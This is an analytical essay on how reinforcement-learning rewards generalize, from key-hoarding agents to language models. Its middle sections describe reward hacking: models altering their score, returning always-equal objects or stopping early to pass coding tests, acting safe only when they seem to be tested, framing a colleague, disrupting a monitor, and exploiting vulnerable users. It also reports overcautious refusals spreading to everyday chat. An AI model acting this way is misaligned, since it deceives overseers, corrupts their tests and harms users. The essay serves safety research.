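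Training the model against a different opponent would show whether the aim of maximizing payoff or the rewarded conduct carries over. Against a partner that always repeats the model's previous move, steady cooperation earns 3 a round and steady defection soon earns only 1, so the same reward would teach the model to cooperate. This model should keep the money in the Dictator Game too if the aim carries over, but become more generous if the conduct does. The comparison would also show whether the selfishness came from the rewarded defection or from reinforcement learning on any such game.

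Defection was a permitted move in the game, but models can also find rewarded behaviour that the designer did not intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports on four training environments, each with an implicit loophole. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

| Weakness in the environment | Shortcut that a model can learn |
|---|---|
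| Rules apply only in some contexts | Appear safe only in situations that look like tests |
| An automatic metric stands in for quality | Copy text that raises the metric |
| The model can reach its own score | Change the score |
| The model judges its own answers | Claim too often that they are correct |

The transfer to new tasks was "structured but limited". This is roughly what one would expect, since each shortcut is a means that works only where its loophole exists. For example, a model can overstate its confidence in almost any task, but it can change its score only where the score is accessible.

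Other models also learned some of the shortcuts by imitating examples from a model that had found them. In several cases a shortcut lasted longer in a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than in one that had learned it by imitation. Ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved while a shortcut became more common, so a developer who tracked only those measures would have had no reason to correct the model.

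### Cheating on coding tests

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a much wider effect, in which cheating in one place leads to other kinds of misconduct elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Outsiders could not examine those models or their training, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with models and tools that anyone can download.

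The experiments used Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion and 120 billion. The models wrote programs for competition problems and earned most of their reward when the tests passed. The researchers left three ways to cheat. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, stop with a success signal before the tests ran, or add a file that changes how the tests behave.

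A model can't exploit a trick it never tries, so the group had to tell the models about the cheats. In one setting, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompts didn't mention the cheats, but the group had first trained each model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them.

Six evaluations measured misconduct outside the coding tasks. A language model graded the answers and flagged them only for clear evil intent, strategic self-interest, power-seeking, deliberate harm or similar. The aggregate score is the average of the six. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, and the runs with the worst misconduct had aggregate scores of 4.0 to 6.4%. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the scores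 for the Olmo runs, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Run with documents alone | Aggregate score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of the five tests other than framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 3.8% |

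Most of the difference between the runs comes from one test. In the highest-scoring run, the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases on that test but misbehaved in about 2% of cases on the others, so it is hard to say that the model turned bad in general.

As a baseline, Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The increase over this baseline was significant for the larger Olmo. The smaller Olmo scored higher, but its baseline had also drifted towards misconduct, so its increase was less clear. The documents about cheating somewhat raised the scores of the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS before any reinforcement learning, whereas the Anthropic study had found no such increase.

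Because of a configuration error, the group also ran a version that combined the documents with the prompt describing the cheats. All four models learned to cheat. Misconduct scores rose significantly for three of them but fell significantly for the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. So learning to cheat doesn't reliably lead to wider misconduct, and can even reduce it.

Cheating may spread less to other tasks when it is a habit than when the model chooses it deliberately. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model's answers close to those it gave before training. In runs with a higher penalty, models more often worked on the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then cheated anyway. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the trick instead of reasoning their way to it, which could explain why the higher-penalty runs showed less misconduct on other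 tasks. This explanation rests on a few runs.

The scores could also be too low. The group added various sentences to the prompt of one high-scoring Olmo model. Sentences indicating that the model was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than instructions to behave well did. The samples were small, and the group tried this on only two models.

Where misconduct spread widely, Golechha and colleagues found different acts, such as framing a colleague, that had never earned the models anything in training. The models were therefore not seeking a means that had become useless. Stopping a program early is a means to passing a test, but Golechha and colleagues did not look for models that do this where there are no tests.

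### A key without a door

One experiment with a language model does include a useless means, a key. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a small text maze with a letter for each square. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and explained that a key, marked K, opens locked doors. The model picked up the key automatically when it stepped on that square.

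When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not on a shortest path led towards the key. In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

These numbers are hard to interpret without baselines. If the key lies on the opposite side of the model from the goal, nearly every wrong move leads towards it, so 75% might not be much higher than chance. An agent indifferent between two equal paths would take each about half the time, and with 100 independent runs, 67.3% is more than three standard errors above that. But the model might favour one path for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a preference for moving right first. Arghal and colleagues ran the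 same maze without the key and found that the model's routes often differed, but they don't report how often it took the path where the key had been.

The detours had little effect on performance. Without the door, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were on a shortest path. In the maze with two paths, it succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 6 points. Performance fell more for the shield-collecting agents, because they gave up apples.

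Arghal and colleagues did not train the model, so nothing in their experiment had rewarded it for keys. They suggest that it associates keys with progress in games, which it would have learned to do in its original training, and that the instruction to take the shortest route doesn't always suppress this association. Another possible cause is the prompt, which told the model that keys open doors and that it must pick up the key before opening one. This could lead the model to consider keys even in a maze without a door.

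Another possible cause is that the model misread the map. For mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct in the reconstructed maze, though the reconstructions were often blurred. They did not apply this method to mazes with keys. A simpler check would be to give the key's function to an object not associated with opening doors, such as a lamp, and then remove the doors. If the model stopped making detours, the cause would be the word "key". If it detoured for the lamp as often as for the key, the likely cause would be the explanation in the prompt.

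### A shared habit or a change of character

The evidence so far allows several explanations of what carries over to other tasks. The simplest applies the key game's arithmetic to choices instead of values. Suppose a model chooses between a selfish and a fair option, and its log-odds of choosing the selfish one are the sum of a weight shared by all tasks and a weight specific to the current task. Training on one task adds equally to both weights, so half of the total increase is in the shared weight.

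Say training raises the log-odds in that task from −2 to 4, which takes selfish choices from 12% to 98%. The shared weight has then risen by 3, so in a new task that also started at −2, the log-odds rise to 1 and selfish choices go from 12% to 73%. The same rise of 3 adds far fewer selfish choices in a task that started at −6, where the log-odds reach −3 and selfish choices go from 0.2% to 5%.

This could partly explain the uneven scores in the coding study, if the Olmo models were already fairly close to framing a colleague before they learned to cheat. It also fits the limited transfer of the loophole shortcuts, because a shared weight affects only tasks where its feature is present. It can't easily explain why the largest GPT-OSS model scored lower after it learned to cheat, since increasing a shared weight should never reduce misconduct.

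A second account is that training changes the model's general character. A network trained on a huge amount of text can write like many kinds of people. Later training settles it into one of them, the helpful assistant, and rewarding an act may shift it towards the sort of character who would do it. On this view, misconduct can spread to acts that share nothing with the rewarded one except that the same sort of person would do them, and good conduct should spread in the same way.

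Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), tested that second prediction at OpenAI. They trained a model on ordinary reinforcement-learning data, but replaced 5% of it with conversations about health in which the reward favoured good conduct, such as admitting uncertainty. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing power. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and 14 of the improvements were significant. It did significantly worse on one evaluation.

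The largest highlighted gain was on coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Rewarding honesty about medicine was thus followed by less cheating on programs, almost a mirror image of the coding study. The score on a test of general misconduct rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that could be due to chance.

The best control comes from a broader version of the training, which covered fifteen traits in twelve fields. Another model trained on the same conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for good conduct improved on seven. Since the conversations were the same, the reward must have caused the change. The coding study and the key experiment can't separate the effect of reward from that of the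 training material as cleanly, because documents or prompts produced some of the effect there.

Caution was among the behaviours that spread. The model with the broader training refused 23.9% of requests in the evaluations, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't account for most of the improvement. But the extra refusals in everyday chat suggest that caution carried over to places where it serves little purpose. This is the study's closest parallel to valuing a key when all the chests are already open.

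The account based on character would be stronger if different kinds of misconduct rose and fell together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on a large suite of evaluations and found only a weak tendency for this to happen. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21% expected by chance. So there may be a common element, but it doesn't explain most of the variation between models.

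Changing the instructions during training is another way to test whether cheating spreads because it marks the model as a cheat. If it does, telling the model that cheating is acceptable should weaken the effect, because following such an instruction is little evidence of character. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructing models to misbehave during training made them less likely to misbehave afterwards. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on the smaller Olmo model, ranging from asking it to cheat to forbidding it. The model learned to cheat with all six, and the effect on misconduct elsewhere was much less clear. They ran each version only once, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

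The third possible explanation is associations from pretraining, which need no reward. The key in the maze is the clearest example, and the documents about cheating that raised two models' scores before reinforcement learning are another. The other two explanations probably also depend on these associations. A model can group fraud in code with framing a colleague only because the text it learned from connects the two, and the character of a cheat consists of such connections. Reward would then determine which of them become stronger.

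The accounts make different predictions about whether agents come to want general-purpose means. If rewarded acts strengthen a shared habit, an agent that learns to reserve spare compute in many kinds of task should also reserve it in tasks that don't need it, much as in the N/(N + 1) calculation. If training shifts character, the outcome depends on what sort of character reserves compute. A careful engineer and a hoarder both do so, but only the hoarder would keep it when it is plainly useless. A reward for finishing jobs doesn't favour either one, so pretraining would probably determine which one the model comes to resemble.

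### Users for whom the trick works and users for whom it doesn't

A model might also learn exactly when a behaviour is rewarded. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this with two kinds of simulated user. Some reward answers that please them in the short run, even if the advice is harmful, while the others want sound advice. Only the first group gives the model a reason to behave badly, and the model can tell the groups apart from cues in the prompt. The first group corresponds to the locked chest in the key game.

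The experiment covered 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO in three environments with three random seeds each. One language model played the users and another scored the harm. The main measure is the gap between harmful behaviour towards susceptible users and harmful behaviour towards other users. A wide gap means that the model exploits the susceptible users but not the others.

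| Environment | Harmful tactic | Correlation of the gap with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach for people with ongoing problems, such as drug use | Encourage the behaviour | −0.84 |
| General chatbot asked about starting something harmful | Encourage the behaviour | +0.81 |
| Chatbot asked about politics | Agree with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the first environment and more in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the second environment step by step until it resembled the first. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to that of the first environment only when they also explicitly stated that some users were vulnerable and made both groups of users write in the same style. Larger models seem to respond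 better to a clear reason for caution and to be better at noticing when a user is seeking approval.

Larger size alone didn't prevent exploitation. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users in the first environment about as much as the smallest chat models did, although chat models of the same size did so very little. The researchers also couldn't predict the outcome from the models' answers before training, when several models showed no gap but later diverged.

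These results suggest that rewarded behaviour doesn't always spread regardless of context. The more capable models often limited the behaviour to the users with whom it earned reward, which psychologists call discrimination. That is reassuring about useless habits but not about harm, because a developer who tests the model on ordinary users will see little of what it does to susceptible ones. Training also included both kinds of user in equal numbers, while the maze with too few keys had no such balance. The experiment measured behaviour only inside the training environments, so we can't infer from it what the models would do with a third kind of user.

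The two designs could be combined to test for general-purpose means. An experimenter would train three models on many kinds of job, then test them on new kinds, with the amount of compute each job needs stated in the prompt. The first model would be rewarded for finishing jobs that all require it to request extra compute, and the second for finishing an equal mix of jobs that do and don't. The third would train on the same jobs as the first, but its reward would not depend on finishing them, to control for the effect of the prompts. If only the first model requested more than the stated amount, reward for using a means would have caused the excess, and mixing in jobs that don't need extra compute would have been enough to prevent it.

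## Trials of larger networks and more varied training data

Eshuijs and colleagues' models encountered equal numbers of susceptible and ordinary users, and the larger models often learned to exploit only the susceptible users. The agent that hoarded keys never encountered a spare key in training. Developers might therefore hope that training on more varied situations, or using a larger network that can represent more distinctions, would teach a model to value a means only where it is useful. The additive learner from the key game gives a first idea of how much each might help.

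### What the mix of contexts predicts

Suppose a resource is useful in N training contexts, where having it is worth 1, and useless in M others, where having it is worth 0. The learner has a weight w on the resource and a weight c on each context. Every context feature has strength s, so a context adds s × c to the learner's value estimate. A large s means the learner represents each context sharply.

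To get every estimate right, w + sc has to be 1 in the useful contexts and 0 in the useless ones. The context weights are then (1 − w)/s and −w/s. Many values of w allow this, and training from zero weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares:

w² + N(1 − w)²/s² + Mw²/s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = N/(N + M + s²)

The learner will assign this value to the resource in a context it has never seen. The formula combines the earlier results for useless contexts (s = 1) and for stronger context features (M = 0).

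The natural comparison for the learner's value is the base rate, N/(N + M), the share of training contexts in which the resource was useful. If a new context comes from the same mix and the learner knows nothing else about it, the base rate is the right guess. The learner's value is always a little lower, and the gap closes as the number of contexts grows. So a high value in an unknown context isn't necessarily a mistake, just as buying spare compute as insurance wasn't. It is a mistake if something in the situation shows that the resource is useless and the estimate doesn't change.

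This learner can recognize a useless context only if it has met that very context before. Suppose it also has a cue, a feature of strength 1 that appears in every useful context and in no useless one, as a visible locked chest might. The same method then gives this value for the resource in a new context without the cue:

w = N/(N(2 + M/s²) + M + s²)

| Useful contexts | Useless contexts | s | Base rate | Value without a cue | Value with a cue |
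|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 100 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

Without a cue, more data with the same mix only moves the learned value towards the base rate. Sharp context features help when there are few contexts, but their advantage disappears once N + M is much larger than s².

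With a cue, the number of useless contexts matters more than their proportion. When N is large, the value approaches 1/(2 + M/s²), which doesn't depend on N. But if no useless context occurs, the cue and the resource always appear together, so the learned value is split between them, as it was between the lit key and the tone for the pigeons.

Sharper context features can also do harm. With nine contexts of each kind, the value rises from 0.08 to 0.20 when s goes from 1 to 3, because the learner can memorize each useless context as an exception and rely less on the cue. A larger network might represent the cue better or might just memorize more, and we can't determine which from this calculation.

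### Two per cent of the levels in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent described earlier was trained only on levels with the coin at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the later version of the key-game paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how many of their training levels had the coin in a random place.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. On ordinary levels, they recorded how often the agent died or got stuck, failures that show a lack of skill. On levels with randomly placed coins, they recorded how often it missed the coin and ran on to the end. This second failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced it further.

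The result is consistent with a learner that uses a cue. Suppose there are 1,000 levels, 20 of which have the coin away from the end, and s = 1. If we treat the end of the level as the resource and the coin as the cue, a learner that ignores the coin assigns a value of 0.98 to an end without a coin, while a learner that uses the coin assigns 0.05. The coin is easy to see and gives a reward immediately, so it is about as good a cue as a designer could provide.

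Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than that, so it had learned a little about the coin without any counterexamples. They did not test a share of counterexamples between 0 and 2%, so the smallest share that helps is unknown.

More levels of the usual kind would probably not have had this effect. The game generates its levels at random, and the variety of obstacles was enough to teach the agent to run and jump in levels it had never seen, but the coin was always at the end.

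Improvement was much slower in a second trial, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. At first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues then let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner and raised the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents got better at finding cheese in random places as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

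The counterexamples in the maze were milder than those in CoinRun. When the cheese is a few squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner loses little by ignoring the cheese until the end. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin could be far from the end of the level. This may explain the difference, although the trials also differ in other ways.

### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

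Neither the end of a level nor a corner is a means, so these trials show how agents learn to ignore a landmark. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the key game in their trials and gave a general account of why a few counterexamples may fail.

An agent might pursue a proxy goal, such as collecting keys, instead of the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy goal there but fall well short on the intended one. In other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training on them never discourages pursuing the proxy.

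Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, some agent that pursues the proxy goal on every level meets this standard. That agent gets the best possible return on the ordinary levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

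With α and ε both at 1%, for example, an agent could pass in training and then lose more than half of its return in a deployment where every level is distinguishing and pursuing the proxy goal lowers return by more than 0.5. The theorem shows only that such an agent exists, and training might never produce it.

Pursuing a proxy goal lowers an agent's average return in training by α times the loss in each distinguishing level, where α is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing. If hoarding keys lowers the return by 10% in a level with spare keys, and one level in a hundred has them, an agent that always hoards loses only 0.1% on average.

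Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training data from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested each agent only on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | The cheese is usually elsewhere | About 10% |
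| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and dish are usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The dish game may have needed fewer counterexamples than the key game partly because a mistake loses more reward. Touching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes to the wrong place gets nothing, whereas a hoarder in the key game can still open its chests later. Lost reward can't be the whole explanation, because in the corner game an agent that stays in the corner also gets nothing, yet ordinary training needed about 10% counterexamples there too.

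Training longer on the same mix helped much less than adding counterexamples. In the dish game, substantially longer training made the agents only slightly more robust.

In the key game, the group also recorded the average number of keys agents carried, a measure of hoarding that Koch and colleagues' first experiment lacked. Trends in this number mirrored those in return, as we would expect if agents lost return by hoarding. The group did not report the critic's estimate for a spare key, so either the value or the hoarding could have faded first.

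Agents also need levels where keys are scarce. Those trained only on levels with spare keys did badly when there were 3 keys and 10 chests. They had never been in a situation where finding keys limited how many chests they could open.

### An adversary that looks for counterexamples

A designer who knows that agents may hoard keys can add training levels with spare keys. Correcting a proxy goal that nobody has thought of is harder. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore train the agent against an adversary, a program that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent gets. An agent that hoards has high regret in levels with spare keys, so the adversary should choose more of them until the agent stops hoarding.

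Their second theorem gives a guarantee for the ideal version of this method. Because the agent in the theorem sees the whole level, a single policy can be the best one in every level and have no regret under any mix of levels. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and an agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including whatever mix it meets in deployment.

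The guarantee holds only if the rewards are correct even in the rare levels, and it covers only levels the adversary can choose. It also weakens if the agent can't see everything, because then there may be no policy that is best in every level. For instance, an agent that can't tell whether the chests are open will have some regret whatever it does with the key.

Choosing levels by lowest return instead of by regret didn't work. In the corner game, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels kept by an adversary that chose this way, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agent learned almost nothing from the kept levels and did badly even on ordinary ones. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return on an impossible level is 0, so the regret is also 0.

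In practice, the group used two adversaries. One stores 4,096 levels and replays those with the highest regret. The other also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, which produces more levels like those on which the agent does badly. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both adversaries need to know the best possible return. The group tried calculating it exactly, which for the key game means comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. They also tried estimating it as the highest return any agent has achieved on that level during training, which requires no knowledge of the game.

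The level-changing adversary with exact regret worked best, preventing the proxy goal in all three games at every tested share above zero. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some worked at lower shares.

### Where the adversary failed

The same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the key game when it had to estimate the best return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that in a level with few chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the estimate is too low.

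This is a particular problem with hoarding. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.8, and the agent always collects every key first and gets 2.3. Its true regret is 0.5. But if its best return there so far is 2.35, its estimated regret is 0.05, and the adversary will tend to choose other levels. The method can find a mistake only if the agent sometimes does better by accident.

The adversary also couldn't help when the training data contained no distinguishing levels, because it had none to replay or copy. A version that could change the numbers of keys and chests prevented hoarding even then. But its designers let it switch between many keys and many chests, so they had already identified the variation that mattered. A developer who worries about spare compute could do the same by varying how much compute each job needs. The adversary is more useful when the developer can vary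 many things and doesn't know which one the agent has failed to learn.

When the group moved the cheese to each possible square in one maze, some agents that did well on average still failed to reach it on a few squares. A high average score on distinguishing levels can therefore hide places where the old preference persists.

### A wider representation of actions

Varying the training data changes N and M in the calculation. Using a larger network might change s or the network's ability to find a cue, but experiments on network size have mostly measured other things.

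Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found in *For SALE* that a wider input can make value estimates worse. They trained an encoder to turn each state and action into a longer list of numbers, 256 by default, that describes where the action leads. The value network receives this list along with the original state and action.

In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent's reward generally rose but sometimes dropped sharply, and the drops came when its value estimates jumped. This looks like extrapolation error, although this agent could act and gather new data. The researchers removed or shrank different parts of the input and found that the parts that depended on the action contributed most to the problem. The size of the replay buffer also affected its severity.

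They suggest that a wider description of actions gives the network more room to assign wrong values to actions it has rarely seen. But a wider description didn't always hurt, and in some settings a smaller input made the estimates less stable.

Their remedy is to keep each estimate used in a training target within the range of values the network gives to recorded actions. The looping state from the offline case shows why this can work. There, the best unrecorded action always had an estimate δ above the recorded one, and the false value grew to 99δ. If the target can use at most q, the recorded action's estimate, each update moves q towards 0.99q, so q shrinks to 0. In Ant, the limit has to hold only until the agent tries the overvalued action and corrects the estimate.

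The complete algorithm, which also includes several other changes, earned on average 276.7% more reward than its predecessor after 300,000 steps and 50.7% more after 5 million. Judging the wider input by reward alone would therefore have been misleading, because the agents improved overall while their value estimates were at times badly wrong.

The experiment widened one input in one simulated robot, so we can't assume that enlarging the whole network would have the same effect. Wider networks had helped Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents partly catch up. Both results concern actions the agent has rarely or never tried. Neither group tested whether an agent overvalued a means in places where the means had become useless.

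### Four sizes of language model

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) compare Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on text versions of four games from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. They used GRPO, which has no critic, so they had no value estimates to check. In two of the games, the model earns an observed reward while the researchers also track a hidden reward that reflects what they want.

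In Boat Race, the intended goal is to complete laps of a track, and the model gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All four model sizes learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden reward was near 0, against a maximum of about 50.

This is poor evidence about means because the reward function rewards the arrows themselves, which makes them more like the key that gives 0.2 reward per step than the key that gives none. The reward also put little pressure on the models to change. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the other models earned by going back and forth.

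Qwen3-235B-Instruct, another version of that large model, has the same number of parameters but got a hidden reward of −9, compared with 48 for the Thinking version. Giving it the same limit on answer length didn't help. The versions presumably differ in their training, which here made more difference than doubling the size of the smaller models from 7 to 14 billion parameters.

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The model receives the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward includes it whether or not one is present.

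| Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 | About 15 |
| 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 | About 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that the difference between the two rewards narrows at 14 billion parameters, but these rounded figures show no narrowing. The larger model scored higher on both rewards. Since the rewards differ only when the supervisor is away, an equal difference suggests that both models took the short path about equally often in those episodes. The larger model may have gained its extra reward by avoiding the tile when the supervisor was watching. If so, it had learned exactly when the shortcut increases its reward, but it still behaved badly when unsupervised. Separate counts for episodes with and without the supervisor would show whether this happened.

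The other two games have no hidden reward. In Island Navigation, most models learned to walk into the water, apparently because the water ends the episode just as the goal does, and ending it quickly avoids further penalties for each step. One run at 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal instead, but the others at that size didn't do so reliably. In Distributional Shift, where lava blocks part of the way, models of all sizes improved steadily.

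The largest models' runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before training had converged, so longer runs might have changed the results. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves didn't fix the failures researchers tested them on. None of these remedies changes the reward or adds situations in which the shortcut earns no reward.

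### Measuring confinement at several sizes

A trial with the key game could measure the effect of network size directly. The experimenter would train small, medium and large networks in nine kinds of room where keys open chests, then put each agent in a new kind of room with no chests. As in the test proposed for spare keys, the experimenter would measure how much the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a key there, averaged over several runs per size.

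We can estimate s from this rise using the formula. If the rise is 0.75 of the value of a useful key, then 0.75 = 9/(9 + s²), so s² = 3. A new network of the same size, trained on nine useless kinds of room in addition to the useful ones, should then show a rise of 9/21, or 0.43. One trained on 99 useful kinds and no useless ones should show a rise of 0.97. A rise far below 0.43 after the mixed training would suggest that the network had learned to use the chests as a cue.

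The experimenter would repeat this for each size and also record the reward in familiar rooms. If the larger networks earned more reward there but showed the same rise in the room without chests, the extra size would have made them more skilled but no better at recognizing a useless key.
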